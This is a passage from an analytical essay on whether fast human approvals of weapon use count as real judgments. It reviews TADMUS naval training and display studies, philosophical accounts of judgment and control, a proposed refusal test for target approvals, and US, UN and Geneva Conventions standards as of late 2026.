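TADMUS researchers also trained whole teams. *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) analyzes an experiment with twelve five-person teams in a simulated combat information center. Some teams learned to recognize signs of stress, help overloaded colleagues and pass on information before anyone asked for it. They watched videos of good and bad teamwork and practiced in two scenarios. Other teams had the same training, and their tactical action officer also summarized the situation aloud every three minutes. The remaining teams had no significant training.

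Observers rated each team's performance from 1 to 7 before and after the training.

| Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Coordination | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Coordination with regular summaries | 4.7 | 5.5 |

Green found a statistically clear effect of training on both performance and teamwork. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears, because the analysis treated each team's easy and hard scenarios as if they came from separate teams. Green also worried that the different observers at the two sites might have scored differently.

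The regular summaries may not have helped. Teams that used them improved by 0.8 points, compared with 0.7 for the other trained teams, and finished with a higher score mostly because they started with one.

Green found no conclusive effect of stress level, which the experimenters raised by adding contacts and making them more ambiguous. But twelve teams are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the hard scenarios may not have been much more stressful than the easy ones. Green, a naval officer, thought that one unidentified aircraft on a threatening course could strain a ship's crew as much as a crowded screen. The experiment therefore supports coordination training for busy teams, but it can't show that such training protects them from stress.

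Green also warned that regular summaries could discourage dissent. If the officer announces that a contact is hostile, a sailor with contrary information may keep quiet, so crews also need training in speaking up. Cohen and colleagues developed a version in which the officer also mentions which evidence is missing, unreliable or contradictory. This could reduce the problem by giving a sailor with a doubtful reading a reason to report it.

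### Teaching officers to question their own conclusions

Cohen and colleagues designed a critical-thinking course for naval officers based on their finding that experienced officers explain conflicting evidence with assumptions and then judge how plausible those assumptions are. One exercise is based on a real incident in which an Aegis cruiser was escorting a flagship through the Strait of Hormuz when two Iranian F-4 fighters took off and began circling their airfield. The circles widened until the fighters were close enough to attack, and the fighters repeatedly locked their fire-control radar on the cruiser. The rules of engagement already allowed the captain to fire.

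Trainees first build a complete story in which the fighters are hostile. It has to explain why Iran would attack, why it would choose this ship and these aircraft, how the pilots found the ship and what they will do next. Trainees then look for evidence that conflicts with the story. In this case, the fighters are circling in plain view, while attackers would normally come in fast and low.

To test their assumptions, trainees imagine that an infallible crystal ball has shown the fighters to be hostile despite the circling, and explain how that could be true. The pilots might be waiting for other aircraft, or distracting the cruiser from an attack elsewhere. The trainees must then assume that each explanation is wrong and find another. Next, they assume that the fighters are not hostile and explain the radar lock, perhaps as harassment or an equipment test. Some of these explanations give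 them something to check, such as whether other aircraft are approaching. The real captain concluded that the pilots meant to harass him, but he kept his ship's defenses ready.

The last part of the course teaches officers to judge whether they have time for any of this or should act at once.

Cohen and colleagues tested the course in two studies. In the first, 40 officers had 90 minutes of training, while 20 others spent the time on a lecture and discussions about problem solving. The trained officers noted an average of 1.4 pieces of conflicting evidence at each pause in a simulated scenario, compared with 0.9 for the others. In the second study, 35 officers had two longer sessions. The number of pieces of conflicting evidence they noted rose from 1.6 to 2.6, and the number of alternative explanations for a contact's behavior rose from 2.7 to 3.8. Although the course had taught them to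 doubt, their confidence did not fall.

Training had a less consistent effect on accuracy. In one of the first study's two test scenarios, 77% of trained officers agreed with an expert about a contact's intent, compared with 43% of the others. In one scenario in the second study, agreement rose from 60% to 81%. Training made no difference in the other scenario of either study. The expert was a retired officer who had designed the scenarios, so he knew what he meant the contacts to be, but his view was not the only defensible one in an ambiguous case.

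The officers also wrote their answers while the scenario was paused, in response to questions that explicitly asked for conflicting evidence and alternatives. The results show that they became better at finding reasons to doubt a conclusion when prompted during a pause. Neither study tested whether they would look for such reasons unprompted, with an aircraft closing at six miles a minute.

### Teaching police cadets where to look

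The police-cadet study *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* tested 90 minutes of training in where to look. One group learned to watch a suspect's hands and hips and to be alert for weapons, while a comparison group had ordinary firearms training that focused on precision and speed. Before and after the training, cadets using live ammunition faced life-size video suspects who drew either a gun or a harmless object such as a passport.

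Among the 60 cadets with usable results, those with gaze training improved more than the comparison group at deciding to shoot armed suspects. The two groups did not differ much when the suspect was unarmed. Cadets with gaze training also began to shoot sooner than they had before, but they did not hit the target sooner, and the comparison group was faster overall.

This pattern would be good news if it meant that cadets had become better at recognizing guns without becoming readier to shoot, but each test had only three scenarios, too few to measure either change well. The lesson for a supervisor is also limited, because a cadet can see whether a suspect is holding a gun, but no single readout shows whether an aircraft is hostile. Training could still teach officers to check the recorded altitude before accepting a report that an aircraft is descending.

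### The TADMUS display

TADMUS researchers designed a display for the captain and the tactical action officer. Hutchins and colleagues describe its six parts, called modules. The top half of the screen is for quick decisions about one contact:

- The track summary shows the contact's current course, speed, height and distance with clear labels, along with the computer's own assessment of whether it is a threat.
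- The track history draws how those figures have changed, and the distances at which the contact and the ship could fire on each other. An officer can see a climb without having to remember earlier heights, which goes further than the Vincennes inquiry's request for altitude on the large screens.
- The response manager shows each required action, such as a warning, as a bar marking the earliest and latest points at which it would be useful. A pointer shows the contact's current distance, and colors show which actions the crew has taken.

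The bottom half supports closer study of the contact and keeps track of others:

- The basis for assessment sets out the evidence for and against hostile intent.
- The comparison to normal values shows whether each known fact fits a typical threat or a typical harmless contact, or is missing. Placing the cursor on an item shows the details, such as the type of radar, so the officer does not have to ask the operator.
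- The priority list and alerts show which contacts need attention and what the crew should do next about each one.

The basis for assessment matters most for an officer who has settled on an answer too early. It lists the evidence for and against each possible conclusion, and what the officer would have to assume to accept that conclusion. The table shows how it might have presented an aircraft like Flight 655.

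| | If the aircraft is a threat | If it is not a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting evidence | Flying toward the ship, no answer to warnings | Climbing steadily, civilian code, no fighter radar |
| Contrary evidence | Climbing steadily, civilian code, no fighter radar | Flying toward the ship, no answer to warnings |
| Assumption needed | The pilot is posing as an airliner | The pilot did not hear the warnings or know whom they were for |

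An officer who looks at the display's "threat" column also has to see the reasons against that assessment. Some evidence suggests that this kind of display works. Hutchins and colleagues cite a study in which Army intelligence analysts showed less confirmation bias when a display explicitly showed how uncertain the enemy positions were.

But the display can't correct false information. If the crew had entered the stray military code from the airfield, the display would have shown it as evidence of a threat. The computer's assessment in the track summary could also produce automation bias, especially if a hurried officer reads only the top half. An officer who no longer has to ask an operator about a radar signal saves time but may not hear the doubt in the operator's voice.

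Hutchins and colleagues report that the display significantly improved the decisions of experienced officers. Johnston, Paris and Smith write in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that the evaluation used pairs made up of a captain and a tactical action officer. Better decisions by a pair do not guarantee better ones by a whole team, so in 1999 Johnston and colleagues were comparing six-person teams that had both the display and training with teams that had neither. A difference between those groups could not by itself show whether the display or the training had helped, although five earlier teams had used the display without the training.

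All the TADMUS training together would have taken about 12½ hours, so the researchers also had to choose what to teach. They gave priority to decision-making and teamwork over stress management, even though the program was about decisions under stress. This was reasonable, because training reduces anxiety much more easily than it improves performance.

### What happens to the time saved

Some of these measures leave the supervisor more time for judgment, though none of them delays a missile. In a hypothetical case, a crew has 90 seconds to deal with an unknown aircraft. If it takes 30 seconds to notice that the aircraft matters and 40 to collect the readings, the supervisor has 20 seconds to weigh them. If alerts and a better display cut each of those two steps to 15 seconds, the supervisor has 60.

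A crew that plans ahead, by preparing its weapons and agreeing on what would trigger a shot, can wait a little longer before it has to fire. In the first study by Cohen and colleagues, 13% of trained officers made such plans at each pause, compared with 6% of the others. Johnston and colleagues also used replays of difficult moments to help teams plan. In one such moment, an aircraft could already fire at the ship while still over its own country, where the rules did not yet allow the crew to warn it.

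Stress-exposure training doesn't give people more time, but it may help them use the time they have better. Critical thinking takes time, so it is most useful to a crew that has gained some. That crew could also fire sooner instead, and then the improvements would do little to protect a harmless aircraft.

### Could drills teach people to fire?

To make drills realistic and exciting, designers often include many attacks. Critics could reasonably object that this teaches crews to fire. If 80% of the contacts in a drill are hostile and both kinds of mistake count equally, the invented crew with a sensitivity of 1.5 makes the fewest mistakes by firing at 57% of the harmless contacts. If half the contacts are hostile, the best rate is 23%. A crew that learned to fire at the 57% rate would be very dangerous on a patrol where almost every contact is harmless.

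An attack can quickly make people readier to fire, as happened in one training scenario that Cohen and colleagues used. Trainees usually held fire when Iranian F-4s approached rapidly. After an Iranian boat fired on them later in the scenario, most chose to engage a similar group of F-4s, although the rules of engagement, read literally, applied in the same way both times. The change was not necessarily a mistake, because an attack is evidence that a country has become hostile. But a crew that is attacked in every drill could start a patrol just as ready to fire, before anyone has attacked it.

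Stress training need not have this effect. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* cites an experiment in which military personnel who had stress-inoculation training were less likely to shoot an unarmed person. The scenarios in the critical-thinking course had fewer contacts than usual, but more contacts whose intent was uncertain. Officers in the first study rarely chose to fire, whether or not they had taken the course. In the scenario where training improved accuracy, a contact might have been on a search-and-rescue mission or using one as cover for an attack. Untrained officers more often judged it hostile, while trained officers tended to offer help.

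Copying the real proportion of attackers would be impractical. If one contact in 100 were hostile, a crew would need about eight TADMUS scenarios, or more than three hours, to meet a single attacker. Instructors could instead include some drills with no attack, tell crews that attacks are far more common in training than at sea, and penalize mistaken shots as heavily as missed attacks. They would also have to reveal what each contact was, so that crews could learn which of their decisions to hold fire were right. The TADMUS scenarios often left this unresolved, which made the experiments more realistic but would make them less useful for training.

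## Whether a fast approval can be a deliberate one

Better training and displays can give a supervisor slightly more time, but many approvals will still take only a few seconds. A skeptic could say that these are not human decisions in any sense that matters, even if a person pressed the button. Whether that is right depends on what a judgment is, which philosophers have long disagreed about.

### Deliberation and its neighbors

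Deliberation means considering reasons for and against an act while still able to refuse it. It does not have to take long. A captain who thinks "it's coming straight at us, but it's climbing" and then decides has deliberated, perhaps in five seconds.

A judgment is a conclusion that a person reaches for reasons and could get wrong. People can reach a judgment through deliberation or through intuition, in which the answer comes without conscious steps, as when an experienced officer sees at once that a contact is a missile. A reflex also comes without conscious steps, but it responds to a single trigger regardless of the rest of the situation. People flinch at a loud bang even when they know it is only a door. Mere assent means saying yes because someone or something proposed it, without forming a view of whether the proposal is right.

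Suppose four supervisors each press the approval button four seconds after a nomination appears. One has weighed the contact's course against its height, one has recognized a missile, one has reacted to the alarm, and one approves everything. Their approvals would look the same in a log of button presses.

### The skeptical argument

The case against fast approvals has three premises and a conclusion:

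1. Human control over the use of force requires human judgment.
2. Judgment requires considering reasons for and against, with a live option to refuse.
3. Severe stress and a short decision window take away the consideration, the option or both.
4. Approvals under those conditions are therefore not exercises of human control.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to find a fault in one of them.

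The conclusion follows only if control requires the person approving the attack to use judgment at that moment. Governments disagree about this, though it is hard to deny that control requires somebody to use judgment at some point. They debated the issue in Geneva in August and September 2026, at the last session of a UN expert group on autonomous weapons. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the British delegate argued that focusing on one person at a single point would miss other important kinds of control. The delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, not necessarily the weapon itself.

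The claim about stress and time is true of some approvals and false of others. In the pooled laboratory studies, stress impaired working memory only modestly and did not stop people from holding back a response they had prepared. Combat may impair people much more than a laboratory stressor does, but captains under attack have held their fire. A short window, however, can completely remove the option to refuse. Suppose a system fires eight seconds after announcing a target unless the supervisor objects, and the image takes ten seconds to open. The supervisor can press the veto button in time, but cannot base that decision on the image.

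Most of the philosophical dispute is about the remaining premise, that judgment requires considering reasons with a live option to refuse.

### Skill without conscious reasoning

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that experts usually need to consider reasons. In a 1980 report for the US Air Force, he and his brother Stuart described five stages of skill, from the novice who follows rules to the expert who simply sees what to do. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they describe a test in which the international chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The brothers inferred that he was not finding his moves by conscious analysis.

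Dreyfus also thought that reasoning could spoil a skill. He liked the example of Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who could still make difficult throws when he had no time to think, but often missed easy ones when he had time to think.

Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, replied in *Thought in Action* (2016) that experts often think about what they are doing and that this generally doesn't hurt their performance. She argues that in many of the experiments where attention did hurt performance, people had to attend to things experts normally ignore, such as which side of the foot had touched a soccer ball. She and the chess player C. D. A. Evans had earlier argued that even quick intuitions in chess involve concepts and reasons, such as the weakness of a king's position.

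Montero seems to have the stronger argument about chess. The Kaplan test involved only one player, and he may still have been able to think about the game while adding numbers. But on either account, a fast response can depend on the details of the situation. Dreyfus would not have called those details "reasons," because he thought that experts respond to them without putting them into concepts. The disagreement matters more when investigators later review the decision. If Montero is right, an officer who recognized a missile can usually say which details identified it, and investigators can check the answer against the recordings. A good officer may be unable to explain the decision if Dreyfus is right, so the lack of an explanation would not show that the officer had used no judgment.

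Neither account is much help to a supervisor who sees only a nomination. Kaplan could see the board. If he had known only that a computer recommended moving the knight, his skill at chess would have been useless. He might have learned when to distrust the computer, but only by finding out which of its recommendations were bad. Supervisors at a distant headquarters often never find out which nominations were bad.

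### Responsiveness to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person can be responsible for an action without having been able to do otherwise. In one of their examples, Sally steers a dual-control car to the right. Her instructor would have made it go right if she had tried anything else, so the car could not have gone another way, but she still steered it.

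In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, people have guidance control over an action when the process that leads to it is their own and responds to reasons. This means that their recognition of reasons to act differently follows a pattern that makes sense, and that they would act on a sufficient reason in at least some possible situation. The theory sets no minimum time for the process, so a three-second approval could qualify.

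But this theory explains when people are morally responsible, and an effective safeguard requires more than that. A supervisor might notice when targets are doubtful but refuse one only if his own family were in the building. He may well have enough control to deserve blame, yet he would stop almost no wrong attacks. Or the refuse button might be disconnected without anyone knowing. A supervisor who approves for good reasons has still made a judgment, as Sally did, but requiring his approval protects nobody. The skeptic is therefore right that an effective safeguard requires a working option to refuse, but wrong that judgment does.

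Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted the theory to machines in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions for the whole system of people and machines, and having a person press the button is not enough to meet either. The tracking condition requires the system's behavior to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designed or used the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it.

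If a machine reliably withdraws a nomination when new images show children at the site, and a supervisor approves everything that remains, the system as a whole responds to the right facts, but the supervisor contributes nothing to that. Tracing might lead to whoever selected and tested the machine, if that person understood it. This could be a respectable form of control, but most people expect a human approver to catch the machine's mistakes, which a supervisor who never sees the evidence can't do.

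### Deliberating in advance

A supervisor may also have deliberated earlier, or other people may have done so when they wrote rules of engagement and planned responses. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman explains why it can be rational to act on an earlier decision. People have limited time to think, so they settle some questions beforehand and rely on the plan when they have to act.

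Several delegates in Geneva made arguments of this kind. Israel's delegate said that people might exercise judgment through a system's design, through mission planning or in the decision to activate it. Canada's delegate said that the necessary measures could come before or during an attack. Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout a system's operation, saying that a human would probably not have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully against threats that arrive within seconds. Singapore thus accepted the skeptic's claim about short windows but did not accept the conclusion that such a system is beyond human control.

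However, a plan only specifies how to respond to each kind of contact. Someone still has to decide what kind of contact is on the screen, and the Vincennes's crew could not have used a rule written in advance to determine whether they were looking at an airliner.

When a machine nominates targets, it also classifies the contacts. The officers who approved attacks on "launchers" may have been thinking of missile trucks in open country, while the software may apply the label to any long vehicle with a raised bed. If an update or a change in enemy tactics alters what the software labels a launcher, the officers' deliberation no longer covers what it nominates. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the UN expert group, addresses part of this problem by asking states to ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.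 That safeguard would not help if the parameters stayed the same and the enemy's trucks changed.

### A refusal test

How long an approval took is less useful to know than whether the person would have refused if the available evidence had pointed the other way. To judge that, an investigator has to imagine the same person with the same habits, stress and time to decide, and change only the evidence.

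"Available" means anything the supervisor could have looked at or requested within the decision window, including the images and reports behind a nomination. Without that condition, a supervisor who approves every nomination could pass the test by pointing out, truthfully, that they would not have attacked a building the machine had not nominated. If the supervisor has no access to the underlying evidence, their approval is at most a judgment about the machine.

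A force can plant wrong nominations in exercises to estimate what a person would have done, which nobody can observe in a single case. The useful measure is the share of wrong nominations a supervisor refuses minus the share of correct ones they refuse. Someone who refuses 10% of nominations at random scores zero, so a record of refusals alone does not show judgment. The online workers who predicted students' results with a computer's help would score roughly 38 points with 10 seconds per case and 57 with 25 seconds. The extra time helped, but they were already using some judgment at 10 seconds.

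Such exercises need a fair number of planted errors, because a supervisor who catches 80% of them has about a one-in-three chance of catching the first five and looking perfect. The chance of catching 20 in a row is about 1%.

Passing the test shows that an approval was a judgment, but not that the person deliberated or was right. The test can also separate intuition from reflex if the exercise varies several cues. An operator who reacts to speed alone would refuse to approve firing on a slower contact, but would still approve firing on one that was just as fast and sending a friendly code.

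### Four approvals

Suppose a captain has permission to fire at an approaching aircraft but waits because a sign he expects from an attacker is missing, as Rogers did at 20 miles. He has clearly deliberated, and his decision to wait passes the test because the missing evidence made him hold back. If he fires a minute later, that approval must be tested separately. He might still have refused if someone had told him that the aircraft was climbing, but a nearby console may have shown this without anyone passing it on. In that case, his judgment responded to the information he received, and the failure was that his crew didn't tell him the aircraft was climbing.

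An expert who recognizes a missile in three seconds and approves the drilled response has not deliberated, but she has probably judged, assuming she would not have identified a missile if the contact had been much slower or on a different path. If weeks of attacks had taught her to see a missile in anything from that direction, she would not have been judging, and nobody could tell this from her response time alone. Even when her approval does depend on the evidence, this means less than it would in a slower decision, because hardly any evidence is available in three seconds.

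An officer at a headquarters who spends ten minutes on a target nomination without opening the file has not deliberated about whether the target is the right one, because nothing in the file could have changed his answer. He may have used the time to deliberate properly about when to strike or which bomb to use, but he merely assented to the choice of target. If an analyst had read the file and would have warned him of a problem, the headquarters as a whole might have deliberated about the target, but the officer's signature would add nothing to the analyst's check.

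A commander switches on an automatic defense that will fire at incoming missiles without further approval. Pressing the switch takes a second, but she may have spent days on the decision. Her approval is a real judgment at that moment if she would have left the system off had she learned that friendly jets were due back or that an airline route crossed the area. That judgment becomes less reliable the longer the system stays on. Suppose a harmless aircraft that the system could mistake for a missile enters the area at random, once every 50 hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives is 2% if the system is on for an hour and 38% if it is on for a day. The judgment remains hers throughout only if somebody keeps watching for such changes and can switch the system off in time.

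The December 2025 draft lists limits that would help keep an advance approval valid, including limits on target types, area, duration and the number of engagements. A later draft dropped the limit on the number of engagements, and the ICRC and several states asked the group to restore it.

A rule requiring every approval to take at least a minute would have forbidden the expert's decision and allowed the ten-minute one. The time taken limits which evidence a person can consult, but it doesn't show whether they used it.

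### What the standards require

Three standards matter most for human approval of weapon use.

| Standard | What it asks for | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US directive on autonomy in weapons | Weapons that allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Policy since January 2023; a Senate committee wants to put similar wording into law |
| Text negotiated under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | "Control and human judgment" to ensure that attacks are lawful | The expert group adopted it by consensus in September; not a treaty |
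| Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions | "Everything feasible" to verify that targets are military | Binding on more than 170 states, but not on the United States |

None of them sets a minimum time for an approval or a test of the approver's condition.

The American standard, in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), mainly governs how weapons are designed. A weapon can meet it by giving a commander the chance to use judgment, even if the commander doesn't use it. A separate provision requires people who authorize the use of these weapons to act "with appropriate care" and within the law of war and the rules of engagement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgment that fits every case.

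The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill goes a little further and would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate levels of judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under that wording, an officer who approved everything without reading it could put the department in breach even if the display was excellent. The bill had not become law by early December.

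Other military policies are similarly general. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes British policy as requiring "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as requiring "appropriate levels of judgment and care."

Delegates argued at length over the order of the words in the UN text. Earlier drafts referred to "human judgement and control." Israel's delegate thought this wording could suggest continuous human control over a weapon's operation, and supported the change to "control and human judgment." Greece's delegate preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. According to the United Nations, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. The ICRC's delegate, who wanted the practical measures to be compulsory, acknowledged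 that even these set no specific thresholds.

The final report also dropped its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. In August, ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had listed those requirements among the elements that states must keep. Their loss matters for the refusal test because a commander can't sensibly approve an automatic defense in advance without being able to predict what it will do, and a supervisor who gets no explanation of a nomination has less to base a refusal on.

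The text may not apply to many human approvals. The December draft covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in. The chair explained before the report's adoption that coverage depends on what a system can do. It would therefore seem to include a ship's defense system that can fire by itself, even in a mode where it waits for a person, but not software that only nominates targets. The US directive is broader because it also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates with weapons that have a human in the loop.

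The expert group recommended that a review conference in November endorse its text and decide on further work. At the conference, states agreed to hold talks aimed at regulating such weapons by 2028 but did not settle whether the result would be legally binding, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

Article 57 comes closest to the refusal test, because it concerns what people did to find out whether a target was lawful. Many states take "feasible" in the article to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Three seconds of checking may be all that is feasible when a missile is ten seconds away, but it would be far too little for a strike that staff had planned for a week. The article also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military, so the duty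 continues after the approval. A separate paragraph requires "all reasonable precautions" for fighting at sea or in the air. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

States should therefore not rush to set a minimum time for approval. Testing the approver's condition would be difficult too, because the attack itself causes much of the stress, and a ship can't replace its captain whenever the captain's heart rate rises. Limits on hours without sleep would be more practical. The nearest existing provision may be one in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that states should train people who approve the use of military AI to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and to reduce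 the risk of automation bias. The provision covers training but not the approver's condition at the time of the decision.

### Judgment and blame

Whether an approval was a real judgment is a separate question from whether the person is to blame for it. A captain who weighs the evidence carefully and fires because of a false report has made a real judgment, but may deserve no blame if he had good reason to trust the report. An officer who studies a file, sees that the building is a school and approves the strike anyway has also made a real judgment, and deserves a great deal of blame.

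The officer who had ten minutes and left the file unopened is to blame for making no judgment about the target. If a supervisor has 20 seconds per nomination, no access to the images and orders to keep the queue moving, their approvals are no more real than the officer's, but most of the blame probably belongs to whoever set up the work. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone," because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. Such a supervisor can still deserve some blame, since someone who knows that the approvals are empty could say so or refuse to continue, although that may take more courage than a superior is entitled to expect.

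A person can also be to blame because of an earlier choice. Fischer and Ravizza hold that drunk drivers can be responsible for a crash they could no longer prevent, because they were in control when they decided to drink. Similarly, a captain who never learned how his displays work might be to blame for a mistake he had no time to avoid once the aircraft appeared. The December 2025 draft says that responsibility can't pass to machines, and it asks states to provide interfaces that people can understand and training in what a weapon can and can't do. If a state has provided neither, punishing the person who approved the weapon's use will not improve later decisions.
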